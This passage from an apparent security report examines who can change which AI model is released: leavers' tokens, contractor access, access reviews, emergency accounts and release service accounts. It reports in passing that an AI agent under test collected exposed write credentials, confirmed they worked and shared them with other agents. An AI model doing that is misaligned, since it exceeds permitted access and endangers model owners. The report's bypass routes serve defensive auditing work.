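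This would matter most when someone returns after a year in a different job. They might request only read access, and the approver might see only that request, while the registry also restored their right to edit the production model. If the company reuses usernames, another person given the same username could presumably inherit the permissions too.

Databricks on Azure also restores a removed user's old permissions when that user is added back, which can happen by accident. Some companies synchronise accounts through a separate connector, and if an administrator deletes a user in the account console but not in the connector, the next sync adds the user again.

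Microsoft prefers deactivating a departing user's account to deleting it, because deletion makes her jobs fail and stops her computing clusters. After deactivation the clusters keep running, but her scheduled jobs still fail unless someone else takes them over. If one of those jobs deploys models, a colleague under pressure may reactivate the account to get the job running. Reactivation restores all her permissions and presumably makes any unexpired tokens usable again. Transferring her jobs and models before her last day removes the reason to reactivate the account, and meets NIST's requirement that the organisation keep access to what she controlled.

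### The 78 days after 3 March

An engineer leaves the invented developer on 3 March. The IT department disables her sign-on account that day, and HR marks her access as removed. But she had also created a personal registry token for a script, and the registry accepts it without checking the sign-on service. The token keeps working until an administrator finds and revokes it on 20 May.

The token was exposed for 78 days, from 3 March to 20 May. Anyone with a copy could have used it, including a former colleague who had the script. The possible harm depends on what the engineer had the right to do. If she owned the production model, someone with the token could have moved the production label. If her only relevant right was to approve changes, they could have given one of the two approvals.

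The safeguards that Databricks describes would not have closed this gap much sooner. According to Databricks' *Monitor and revoke personal access tokens*, the platform automatically revokes tokens unused for 90 days. If the engineer last used hers on 3 March, that would have happened around 1 June, and any later use would have restarted the count. Databricks recommends that tokens last less than 90 days, but an 89-day token created on 2 March would have lasted until 30 May. By default, tokens can last up to 730 days.

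Databricks also gives administrators a report that they can filter for tokens belonging to inactive users. Running it on 4 March would have revealed her token if someone had already deactivated her in the registry, but otherwise the filter would probably have missed it.

An auditor could miss the 78-day gap too. GAO's test for leavers compares a system-generated list of enabled accounts with a list of people who have left. If the auditor takes the accounts from the sign-on service, the engineer passes, because IT disabled her account there on the right day. The auditor would have to include the registry's own accounts and tokens to find the gap. A periodic access review might also have found the token earlier. Whether the auditor can still rely on the approvals depends largely on what the token could do and whether anyone used it.

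### Contractors and partners

The developer's HR system may never record a contractor's departure, because the contractor works for someone else. Suppose an outside firm tests the invented developer's models and one of its staff resigns. The firm closes his email account and takes back his laptop. Unless the firm also tells the developer, his registry account stays open, and checking accounts against the developer's own list of leavers will never reveal it.

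NIST's control on external personnel, PS-7, requires outside firms to notify the organisation, within a set time, when staff with credentials or system privileges leave or transfer. The organisation should put its personnel security requirements in the contract and monitor whether the firm complies. GAO adds that management remains responsible for work it hands to others, so a developer can't dismiss the open account as the testing firm's mistake.

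Notification still depends on the outside firm remembering to report a departure. An expiry date is more reliable because access ends unless someone at the developer renews it. If contractor accounts last 30 days, an unreported departure leaves at most 30 days of exposure, provided that the expiry also covers tokens and nobody renews the account out of habit. Shared accounts need more care because they can stay in use after one person leaves. Both NIST and GAO call for changing the password whenever a member leaves the group.

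Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat reached the model that same day. One of them still worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location, and was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story.

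Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and that Anthropic saw no indication that the activity had affected its own systems.

The reports of this case describe people using Mythos Preview by sending it requests. None describes anyone copying, replacing or promoting a version of its weights, so the case is not evidence that anyone got past a release approval.

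A better process for removing leavers' access would not have helped either, since The Next Web described the person as currently employed by the contractor. Tighter limits on the original grant might have helped, because if the contractor's credentials had worked only for the models its staff needed, guessing another model's location should not have been enough to use it.

Access is harder to keep up to date when partner companies' employees have it too. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Some of them will change jobs or leave, and Anthropic's HR department would have no record of it.

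## What do periodic access reviews catch, and what do they miss?

A joiner-mover-leaver process works only if someone notices that a person has joined, changed jobs or left. Companies use access reviews to catch the changes that nobody reported. At regular intervals, a responsible person decides whether the holder of each access right still needs it.

GAO's manual calls for periodic reviews but doesn't set a frequency. According to *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), organisations usually have to hold one a year, but some hold one every quarter because they worry that too few reviewers will take part and the review will fail.

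### How a review runs

If the invented developer reviews its promotion rights every quarter, each review has five steps:

1. An administrator extracts a list of every right that can affect a release.
2. Software sends each right to someone who should know whether the holder needs it, such as the holder's manager or the model's owner.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses each right, and the software records the decision.
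4. An administrator removes the refused rights.
5. Someone confirms that the rights are gone.

Reviewers can't refuse a right that isn't on their list. If the administrator extracts the list from the registry alone, it will cover only the approvers, registry administrators and model owners, who make up 17 of the 37 identities that can affect a release. It will omit the other 20, whose power comes from cloud or storage permissions. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a guide from an industry body, check a developer's list of models against training job logs and deployment pipelines. The developer could similarly check its list of rights against its cloud permissions, storage permissions and personal tokens.

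When a model's owner reviews who has access to it, they may have to certify their own access. For example, the researcher who owns the production model's entry and later became an approver would receive a list that includes herself, so the software should send that line to someone else. Finding a reviewer for the registry administrators is harder. Few people outside the group understand what they do, and if the four administrators review each other every quarter, they have an obvious reason to be lenient.

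Reviewers may also approve rights they don't understand, such as MLflow's EDIT, which is more powerful than it sounds. Bulk approval makes it easier to approve rights without reading them. GitLab's *Lumos Access Reviews Guide*, the company's instructions for its own reviewers, lets them approve, reject or modify access in bulk. This is useful for removing everyone's access at once when a whole team has left, but a manager with 80 lines to check can use the same feature to approve them all. Asking for reasons doesn't necessarily help. One expert told Baumer and colleagues about a review that required a note for each right, in which one reviewer just typed question marks.

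When a reviewer rejects someone's access, that person keeps it until someone removes it, and removing one grant may not be enough. An administrator might remove a researcher from her old team's role and close the ticket while she keeps the same access through a direct grant. Whoever confirms the removal should recalculate her effective access instead of checking the ticket.

A review covers only the access rights that exist on the day the list is extracted. If a cloud administrator gives himself write access to weight storage in February, replaces a file and removes the access an hour later, that access won't appear in the January or April list. Someone would have to search a log of permission changes to find it.

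### How accurately reviewers decide

The most useful evidence from a real company comes from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021; reprinted in Kern, 2026), which uses the records of one quarterly review at a large European company. In that review, 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the rights, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

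A removal rate of 1.2% could mean that nearly all the rights were appropriate. To look for wrong approvals, Groll and colleagues built a statistical model of each reviewer's decisions and used these models to predict what the other reviewers would have decided about the same right. Models built from similar decisions counted for more. With a strict threshold, the method flagged 33 approvals among 36,181 decisions about one application, and experts confirmed that 30 of them were wrong. Nobody knows how many wrong approvals the method missed, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the review.

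Some of the mistakes came from splitting one person's rights between reviewers. Two employees had left during the previous month, and their manager, who knew this, rejected their rights. A system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four of their other rights. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

Baumer and colleagues asked ten access management experts what share of rights in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. If that share held at the company Groll and colleagues studied, its reviewers removed only about one in 19 excessive rights. The comparison is loose because the experts were estimating for organisations in general.

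Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answers. They had 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security, review 160 rights in an imaginary marketing department. Half the rights were excessive, and a short description of each team's work gave participants enough information to identify them. On average:

- Participants kept 56.1% of the rights, when the correct share was 50%.
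- Of the rights they kept, 21.6% were excessive. That works out at about 19 of the original 80, so they caught roughly three-quarters.
- They also removed about nine rights that people needed.

One participant approved everything and another refused everything. Spending longer didn't make people more accurate overall, although the six who finished within six minutes did considerably worse than average.

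Real reviewers have more reason to approve access than these students did. Baumer and colleagues point out that a reviewer who wrongly removes a right soon hears about it and takes the blame alone, while a wrong approval may go unnoticed and everyone who approved the same right earlier shares the responsibility. But a real manager knows the staff, and the students had only a page of instructions.

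These findings are thin evidence about reviews of promotion rights, which neither study covered. Baumer and colleagues cited only four earlier papers on access reviews, and Kern knew of no research outside the dissertation on how to tell whether review decisions were correct. GAO's manual explains how to test a review but doesn't measure reviewers' accuracy. Baumer and Kern also worked for Nexis, which sells the software the students used, though the results are unfavorable to access reviews.

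A low removal rate is not necessarily good news, since the company that removed 1.2% of rights had at least 30 wrong approvals in a single application. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the percentage of rights that reviewers remove and considering less frequent reviews if they change little. Before reviewing less often, the invented developer could add a few harmless dummy rights that any attentive reviewer should refuse, and count how many are approved. An easier check is to ask reviewers how well they think they did, because the students' ratings of themselves matched their accuracy fairly well.

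### What a reviewer of promotion rights should see

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (*To Authorize or Not Authorize*, 2014) concluded, partly from interviews, that reviewers need to know about the users, their jobs, their rights and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface on this basis and compared it with two commercial systems in a study of 340 people. Their interface made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. Better information therefore seems to speed up reviews more reliably than it prevents mistakes.

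Even so, a reviewer has little chance with the list that many systems produce. For the researcher who became an approver, the two versions might look like this:

| | A typical list | A useful list |
|---|---|---|
| Right | EDIT on the customer model | Can register a version and move the production alias |
| Source | Research team | Research team, plus a direct grant |
| Reason | None | A project that ended last year |
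| Last use | None | Moved the alias once, 14 months ago |
| Combination | None | Is also an approver, so can submit a version and approve it |

The first row has to come from a calculation of effective access. The date of last use is a useful hint, but an approver who has approved nothing since spring may have been on leave, and a right used yesterday may have been used improperly. Kern adds that access logs are often unavailable, and that regulations may restrict their use because employers could monitor staff with them.

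Reviewers are most likely to miss a conflict between two permissions, because each reviewer may see only one of them. The head of the release team might confirm that the researcher should be an approver, while her former manager confirms that she still helps with the model. Software should look for such conflicts before the review starts. Kern and colleagues interviewed managers at six companies and found that five mostly did this by labelling permissions by purpose and listing which labels conflict. At one financial company, 14 labels and 32 forbidden pairs replaced 12,295 rules. The hypothetical developer might need only three labels, for submitting, approving and releasing, and a rule that nobody may have two of them for the same model.

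### How long a wrong grant can last

The day after a quarterly review, an administrator at the invented developer mistakenly gives a researcher the right to move the production label. The next review is about 90 days later. Even if the reviewer rejects it immediately, the administrator has 14 days to remove it, so the researcher can keep the right for about 104 days, long enough for seven fortnightly releases.

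This assumes that everyone does their job on time. If reviewers take three weeks to answer, a wrong grant can last 125 days. If a reviewer approves it by mistake and catches it only at the next review, it can last 194 days. Reviewers who, like the students, caught about three-quarters of wrong grants would leave the rest in place until that second review.

| Arrangement | Longest a wrong grant can last | Fortnightly releases in that time |
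|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review, removal within 14 days | 104 days | 7 |
| Quarterly review, three weeks to decide, removal within 14 days | 125 days | 8 |
| Quarterly review, one mistaken approval, removal within 14 days | 194 days | 13 |
| Quarterly review, removal within one day | 91 days | 6 |
| Monthly review, removal within 14 days | 44 days | 3 |
| Right expires after 30 days without renewal | 30 days | 2 |

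Reviewing monthly helps far more than removing rights faster, but it triples the work. Baumer and colleagues warn that an organisation may not finish one review before the next begins. The developer could vary the pace, with monthly reviews for the 37 identities that can affect a release and yearly reviews for ordinary office software.

### Continuous automated checks

Software can check access rights against a set of rules every day. At the invented developer, it could flag anyone outside an agreed list who can move the production label, or anyone who can both submit and approve. This check would probably have found the researcher's mistaken grant within a day. GAO's manual interprets "continuous" monitoring as checking often enough to support decisions based on risk, so a daily check could qualify, and a weekly one might too.

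The software finds only what its rules describe. It can detect that a researcher has left the team, but not whether she still has to help with a handover. Kern and colleagues tried to widen the rules by learning them from past permission changes at a company with 35,559 digital identities. They found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted 20 strong patterns. Company experts reviewed a selection and agreed that it included likely cases of excessive access, but checking them all would have taken too much effort.

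Another system that Kern describes sends proposed changes to staff who know the work and can accept or reject them. In its trial at a financial company, no such staff were available, so the researchers had a program reject 20% of the proposals. The trial showed that the software could simplify a large set of permissions, but not how well people would judge the proposals.

### Rights that expire unless someone renews them

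Expiry dates can limit employees' rights as well as contractors' accounts. The developer could let every promotion right lapse after 30 days unless someone renewed it.

The case for expiry is that access ends when nobody acts to renew it. In the review that Groll and colleagues studied, reviewers left 3,461 decisions unmade. Under an ordinary review, those rights would remain unless the company had a rule for removing them. With expiry, they would end automatically, without a refusal or a removal ticket. On this view, short end dates would remove most forgotten rights before a review started, leaving the developer little to review.

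But someone must still decide who may renew expiring access. The holder will usually ask to keep it, and a busy manager can approve a renewal as carelessly as a line in an access review. Expiry may make careless approval more likely by increasing the number of decisions. At one decision per identity, reviewing 37 identities every quarter takes 148 decisions a year, while renewing them all every 30 days takes about 450.

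The closest experimental evidence supports this reply only indirectly. Baumer and colleagues preselected "reject" for a third of their students, so keeping a right took a deliberate choice, as renewal does. These students removed 77 of the 160 rights on average, compared with 68 for students with no preselection. But their decisions weren't significantly more accurate, and they tended to remove more of the rights that people needed. With 34 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. It also didn't involve holders asking to keep their access.

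Temporary access seems most useful for rights that people need only occasionally. An engineer who moves the production label once a fortnight could receive that right for the day of the release, with someone else approving it each time. The approver would then be judging a request for a specific version, which is easier than deciding whether a colleague generally needs access.

The developer would still have to review who can renew access rights or grant them without an end date. That list would be much shorter, but it would include all four registry administrators, since any of them could give themselves a right that never expires.

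## How can emergency accounts exist without undoing release approval?

A developer can't let all strong access expire, because it may need some of that access most when nobody can renew it. If the invented developer's sign-on system fails while its model is giving customers dangerous answers, the people who would normally withdraw the model can't log in. Developers therefore keep break-glass accounts, which have strong rights and are only for emergencies. These accounts can usually bypass the two-approver rule, so anyone who can open one has a promotion right.

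### What counts as an emergency

Cloud companies write mostly about outages of the sign-on system. Microsoft also describes ways administrators can lock themselves out. In one, every administrator needs approval to activate their role, but all the chosen approvers have left the directory, so nobody can approve anything. The same could happen to a release gate. The invented developer would have a milder version of this problem if five of its six approvers didn't answer the phone on a public holiday. A harmful model is a different sort of emergency because it can require action within minutes while every system is working normally.

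AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends a separate process for each kind of failure, because people are tempted to overuse a general one. It gives the example of staff who use emergency access because making changes directly is easier than going through a pipeline. A release team with a deadline has the same temptation.

When sign-on works but the approvers are unavailable, temporary access may be enough. Google Cloud has a tool that gives selected responders a role for a limited time without waiting for approval. It can require a justification, and it records who held the role and when. The developer can then reserve the sealed break-glass account for times when normal sign-on fails.

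That account has to be exempt from some of the usual rules. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts, which administrators create during a crisis and should remove automatically after a set time, from "accounts of last resort", which stay available indefinitely. A break-glass account kept in a safe for years is an account of last resort. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026), part of the agency's security manual, calls for disabling privileged access after 45 days of inactivity, which would lock this account before most emergencies. Microsoft exempts such accounts from automatic clean-up, and Google Cloud from the joiner-mover-leaver process. A named person has to be responsible for the account, because no HR event will prompt anyone to check it.

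### From the safe to the review

Suppose sign-on fails at 01:00 and an engineer at the invented developer needs the emergency account. She first confirms the emergency, for example by checking that both the main and standby sign-on systems are down, and opens an incident record. Then she collects the credentials.

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, and Google Cloud advises most organisations to have no more than five. Google Cloud prefers physical safes to a password manager and suggests keeping the password and the security key in different places. If different people control the two places, opening the account takes two people even when the registry is down. If one person can open both, that person belongs on the list of identities that can affect a release. AWS also allows a software vault, which records who took the password. But a vault that depends on the normal sign-on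 system would fail whenever that system did.

The engineer signs in with a hardware security key, a small device she must have with her. Microsoft advises using a different sign-in method from the administrators' usual one, so that one failure doesn't disable both. It also advises exempting emergency accounts from policies that might block a sign-in, such as a rule requiring a company-managed laptop. The engineer therefore faces fewer technical barriers than an ordinary administrator, which makes the safes more important.

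Microsoft's main design doesn't tie the emergency account to any one person, so the log shows the account's name and not the engineer's, and the developer depends on the safe's register to find out who used it. Both Microsoft and AWS offer individual emergency accounts as an alternative. These require more long-lived credentials, but they seem worth the trouble for an account that can release a model.

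Her sign-in should immediately alert people who can't use the account. Microsoft recommends an alert for every sign-in. AWS's suggested rule notifies the security team of activity outside a declared emergency, so it could miss someone who uses a real outage as cover for releasing a model. Google Cloud's sample rule counts events over an hour, so a warning might arrive after customers have used the wrong model for most of that hour.

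Before changing anything, the engineer enters a reason and the incident number. A reviewer can check the number against other records, whereas a reason like "urgent" is almost useless. The account itself can't have an end date, so her session should end automatically after, say, an hour.

The logs should go somewhere the person using the emergency account can't alter them. AWS sends them to a separate account used only for logs. This protects them only if the emergency account has no rights there, which the developer has to check because emergency accounts often have the highest administrator role. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some activity under these accounts may not be logged, so it wants staff to document who used the account, why, and what they did. GAO has auditors consider whether reports on the use of privileged accounts are complete and accurate.

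Afterwards, the account's custodian changes the credentials and tests the new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests automating the change with a password manager. Google Cloud advises against automation because the tool would need the highest administrator rights and would attract attackers. Google Cloud's advice seems better for an account that staff use a few times a year, since changing the password by hand takes little work. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also recommends changing credentials every 90 days and immediately after staff changes.

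Someone independent of the engineer then reviews what happened. Microsoft has reviewers decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then check the logs to confirm that the person's actions fitted the authorised purpose. Reviewers should check the logs even when the emergency was real, because an engineer who opened the account to repair sign-on could also have moved the production label.

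The developer also needs to run drills, at least every 90 days on Microsoft's schedule and whenever relevant staff change. Each drill should test whether the password works and whether the alert reaches someone.

### Stopping, returning and releasing

A developer can separate the powers to stop a model, return to a version that approvers have already accepted, and release a new version, so an emergency account doesn't have to include all three.

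Someone who can only stop the model can cause an outage but can't give customers an unapproved version. The developer could let every on-call engineer stop the model from their normal account, and keep a sealed credential for when sign-on fails. It should first test that the command only stops the model and doesn't bring back an older version. Rejecting a version in SageMaker, for example, can bring back an older one.

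Returning to an approved version is riskier, but often the right response. Google notes that an organisation's own changes cause a large share of the production problems that need human attention, so the first step in an incident is typically to undo the suspect change. Two approvers have already accepted the old model, so the engineer on call doesn't need to judge a new one.

Emergency releases bypass the protection that approvals provide. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes how to do this in Binary Authorization, a service that blocks software packages unless they meet a policy. Adding one label to the deployment request overrides the block, and the service logs the event even if the package would have passed. Unless the developer restricts the label separately, anyone who can deploy software could apparently use it to release an unapproved package, though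 the log might reveal this afterwards. In a related product, Google Cloud asks for a typed justification, but a person in a hurry can enter any text.

The case for letting one engineer return to an old version is weaker if that version has a known safety fault. Suppose the developer discovers that a certain phrasing gets version 11 to explain how to make a dangerous toxin. Version 12 fixes this, but a week after its release it starts crashing, and at 03:00 the engineer on call goes back to version 11. The gate lets version 11 through because the registry still has two valid approvals for it, both given before anyone knew about the fault.

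Google sees problems both with letting staff return to any earlier version and with banning all such returns. An old version may bring back a known weakness, which attackers are more likely to have reliable ways of exploiting, but a total ban leaves staff with no stable version to return to after a bad update. Google's compromises include a list of versions that nobody may reactivate and a minimum acceptable version number. It often raises that minimum only in the release after a fix, once the fix has proved stable, so the engineer could still return to version 11 until then. That may be sensible for many software bugs, but if the model explains how to make a toxin, the developer should probably bar version 11 as soon as version 12 replaces it. If version 12 then fails, the engineer can stop the model and accept an outage.

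So a fairly large group can have the power to return to an earlier version if it covers only a short list of versions that the approvers update at each release. One person could have permission to remove a version from the list, but restoring it should require two people, since that is effectively a new release decision. Google warns that an attacker may otherwise step back through permitted versions until reaching a vulnerable one. The serving software should also check the old file's hash, because someone may have replaced the file while it was out of use.

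### One person or two

Under dual authorization, a system runs an action only after two authorised people approve it. NIST recommends this to reduce the risk from insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces an older version of the text, which went further and said that organisations "do not require" dual authorization in such cases.

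Decisions about emergency access to a harmful model are easiest if the developer treats stopping the model and replacing it separately. One person should be able to stop it, because once it is off, customers no longer get dangerous answers and the replacement can usually wait for a second approver. This argument fails if the outage itself puts people at risk, for instance because a hospital depends on the model. NIST has a separate control for overriding access rules in such situations, which requires the organisation to define in advance who may do so and under what conditions, and to keep an audit record. For the most sensitive models, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes dual authorization for critical operations.

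The delay added by requiring a second approver depends largely on staffing. Suppose each of the six approvers has a 30% chance of answering within 15 minutes at 03:00, independently of the others. The developer then has about an 88% chance of reaching at least one, but only a 58% chance of reaching two. If it instead pays three approvers to be on call, and each answers 95% of the time, it can reach two more than 99% of the time. AWS similarly recommends stand-in approvers and escalation up the management chain, both in and out of office hours.

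The calculation is too optimistic when one cause, such as a phone network failure, makes everyone unreachable. Microsoft lists such a failure among its reasons for having emergency accounts. In that case, the developer could let one person release a version for an hour, after which the serving software would stop it unless a second approver had agreed. Customers might still get an unapproved model during that hour.

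### Five uses in one year

Apart from drills, staff at the invented developer use the break-glass account five times in a year.

| Date | Reason given | Action | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Sign-on outage | Restarted the serving software | 14 February |
| 3 April | Dangerous answers | Stopped the model | 4 April |
| 19 June | New version crashing | Returned to the previous version | 20 June |
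| 24 August | Approvers not answering | Not documented | Never |
| 30 November | Sign-on outage | Repaired the sign-on settings | 2 December |

On 24 August, someone had the account open from 01:40 to 02:30. The production label pointed to version 25 before and after, so the registry's current state gives no sign that anything happened. To find out which model customers received, an investigator has to combine several records:

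- The safe's register shows which engineer took the credentials.
- The registry's log shows that the account moved the label from version 25 to version 26 at 01:52 and back at 02:21.
- The serving software's log shows that it loaded a new file at 01:58 and another at 02:23, with the hash of each.
- The approval records, which the account couldn't edit, contain the hash of each registered version and show one approval for version 26.

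If the hashes match versions 26 and 25, customers received version 26 for 25 minutes with only one of its two approvals. From the label alone, a reviewer would have estimated 29 minutes and couldn't have confirmed which file the software loaded.

Without the hashes, if the account could write to weight storage, the investigator could not rule out that the engineer had replaced the file behind version 25 and that customers had kept receiving the replacement after she signed out. The doubt would last until someone next compared the file in service with the approved one. If that happened on 7 September, the period in doubt would be 14 days instead of 50 minutes, unless a complete storage log showed that nobody had written to the file. The investigator should also check whether the account was used to give anyone a new right that night, since that right would still work after the custodian changed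 the password.

Good records can show what customers received, but the review still failed in one of five uses. An auditor has to consider that before relying on the approvals. The evidence may also be lost during the delay. If the developer keeps serving logs for 90 days, the entries for 24 August are deleted on 22 November, and an auditor who arrives in January can't reconstruct what happened that night. Microsoft advises preserving the logs as soon as the alert goes off.

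## What changes when the right to release belongs to a service account or an AI agent?

Most releases are routine, and software usually carries them out. A common design gives the promotion right to one service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. Suppose the developer in our example creates a service account called "release-bot" and stops everyone else from moving the production label. Once two approvers have accepted version 12, a job in the release pipeline logs in as release-bot, checks the approvals and moves the label.

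A model owner can then no longer release a version with one command, and an auditor has a single account to watch. But anyone who can read release-bot's credential, act as release-bot or edit the job it runs can also promote a version, and the registry may not list any of them.

How much someone who takes over release-bot can do depends on which system checks the approvals. If the registry itself blocks label changes that lack two approvals, they can release only approved versions, though these may include an old one with a known fault. If the job checks the approvals and the registry accepts any label change from release-bot, they can release anything. The registries' own permission systems don't count approvals, so it is probably more common for the job to check them.

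### The people behind the account

The right to act as another identity is easy to miss because it often doesn't mention models. AWS publishes a ready-made policy for the roles that SageMaker jobs run under. It lets a job update the record of any model version, including its approval status, and create new serving endpoints. It also lets the job pass a role to SageMaker, which can then use that role's rights. AWS's summary mentions passing only "the execution role", but the policy covers every role in the account, as long as SageMaker is the recipient. The policy alone allows only reading from storage, but if one of those roles can write to weight storage and SageMaker is allowed to use it, a job with this policy might be able to gain write access too.

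The job may also load a shared script, a software package or a container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run) from outside the file that defines it. Anyone who can change one of these can change what release-bot does. In Unity Catalog, if release-bot owns the production model, even a researcher who can only register versions may be able to run code as release-bot through a deployment job.

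To list these people, the auditor starts from release-bot and works backwards through each way of using its rights. At the invented developer, the result might look like this:

| Way of using release-bot's rights | Where the auditor looks | People found | Not already counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read its stored key | Permissions on the secret store, and any copies of the key | 6 | 6 |
| Act as release-bot or create a new key for it | Cloud identity permissions | 11 | 9 |
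| Edit the job or something it loads | Write access to the code, and the rules on reviewing changes | 14 | 10 |
| Control the machine that runs the job | Administrators of the build machines | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 36 | 27 |

One account has the promotion right, but 27 people can use it. Ten of them can do so only by editing the job, so they can no longer use it if every change to the job needs a second person's review and they can't switch that rule off. If the developer also removes the stored key, four of its six readers lose access, while the other two keep it because they are cloud administrators. That leaves 11 cloud administrators and two people who run build machines, 13 in total.

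### Stored keys and short-lived credentials

Removing the stored key means changing how release-bot proves its identity. An administrator creates a long-lived key once and copies it into the pipeline's settings. The key usually works from any computer until someone revokes it.

The alternative is a short-lived credential issued to a verified workload, meaning a running program whose origin another system has checked. When a job starts, the pipeline platform gives it a signed statement identifying the job and its code repository and branch. The cloud provider checks the signature, compares the statement with an administrator's rule, and returns a credential that might last an hour.

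| | Long-lived key | Short-lived credential |
|---|---|---|
| How the job gets it | An administrator copies it into the settings | The cloud provider issues one for each run |
| Where it tends to leak | Code, logs, container images, laptops, backups | Logs or memory of a running job |
| How long a leak lasts | Until someone revokes the key | Until the credential expires |
| What the log can show | The account's name and a network address | The account's name and the run that requested the credential |

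If the developer replaces a stored key every 90 days, a thief who copies it on the first day can use it for 2,160 times as long as a one-hour credential. With a shared key, the log shows only that release-bot moved the label at 14:10, and any of the six readers might have been responsible. If the log records a run number instead, an auditor can trace the change to the version of the job that ran and usually to the person who started it.

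Short-lived credentials don't restrict people who can edit the job, because each run gets a new one. The administrator's rule also determines who has access. If it accepts any job from the company's code platform instead of one named job on one protected branch, every engineer who can create a repository may be able to act as release-bot. Auditors should still ask to see that rule when told that the pipeline has no stored keys.

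A temporary credential can also keep working after its holder has lost the right to use it. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied applications on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, and on two similar platforms. Hugging Face used signed tokens to control access to its applications but didn't cancel the tokens when an application changed owner, so a previous owner's token could still open the application.

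MLflow's built-in login doesn't offer short-lived credentials. Release-bot would be an ordinary user, and the pipeline could supply its username and password through two environment variables. Users can change their own passwords, so anyone who obtained release-bot's password could also lock the pipeline out.

### How often these credentials leak

The clearest count of leaked credentials that could change models is three years old. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, a study for Lasso Security, searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face and found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. The organisations included the publishers of Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, models with millions of downloads. Lanyado confirmed the access by creating a test repository in the official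 Llama account.

Anyone with a token like that could have replaced a published model without approval. Meta, Google and Microsoft were among the organisations that revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado told them.

Newer studies are broader but provide less information about write access. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than the year before. In a separate article, GitGuardian counted over 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys, about the same as in 2024. That number counts appearances in code and doesn't show how many keys could be used to change a model, since some may be duplicates, expired or read-only.

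Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, found verified leaks at 65% of the leading private AI companies it examined that had a presence on GitHub. Wiz found one company's Hugging Face token, which gave access to about 1,000 private models, in a deleted copy of a code repository. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies failed to reach them or got no reply.

Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public AI applications and found 3,418 different tokens written into the code or container images of 4,846 of them, though only 125 of the tokens were Hugging Face keys. One official application from Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's own account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other applications. Anyone trying to identify who had used that account would have had to consider everyone who could download any of the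 77 images.

Write tokens were still publicly exposed in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an AI agent the company was testing in July gathered 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access, checked that they worked and shared them with other agents.

Leaked credentials also often keep working for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Its sample covers public code in general, much of which may belong to hobbyists. A company would probably revoke the key to its release pipeline faster if it knew about the leak.

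Secrets also leak from private systems. GitGuardian analysed data from an attack in which malicious software packages stole secrets from 6,943 machines, and 59% of these were build machines that run automated jobs, as release-bot's would be. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Secret stores can also leak. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on credentials in agent systems, notes that Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to its customers' stored secrets in 2024, but adds that this doesn't prove that anyone copied or misused all of them.

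### Default passwords

An intruder can get in without a leaked key if the administrator never changed the default password. MLflow's published default password is now a recorded vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker could use the password over a network to run code as the administrator. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which considered the attack easy to automate but recorded no exploitation.

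An auditor can't rule this out by checking the configuration file, because MLflow uses the administrator password in that file only if the administrator account doesn't exist yet. If someone started the server with the default password and later wrote a stronger one into the file, the file would look safe while the old password presumably still worked. A more reliable test is for the server's administrator to try the default login in front of the auditor and show that it fails.

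### Owners, rotation and retirement

A service account, like a break-glass account, has no leaving date. Of the credential policy breaches GitGuardian found at its customers, 60.4% involved secrets that were overdue for replacement, and another 15.6% involved duplicate secrets.

The hypothetical developer should therefore name an owner for release-bot and record what the account is for, which job uses it and what it can access. NIST's account management control covers service accounts as well as personal ones, so the usual requirements for approval, review and removal apply. When the owner leaves, the leaver process should assign the account a new owner, as it would for a production model.

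The developer also has to replace the key, like any shared password, whenever someone who can read it leaves. If six people can read it and each stays three years on average, that happens about twice a year.

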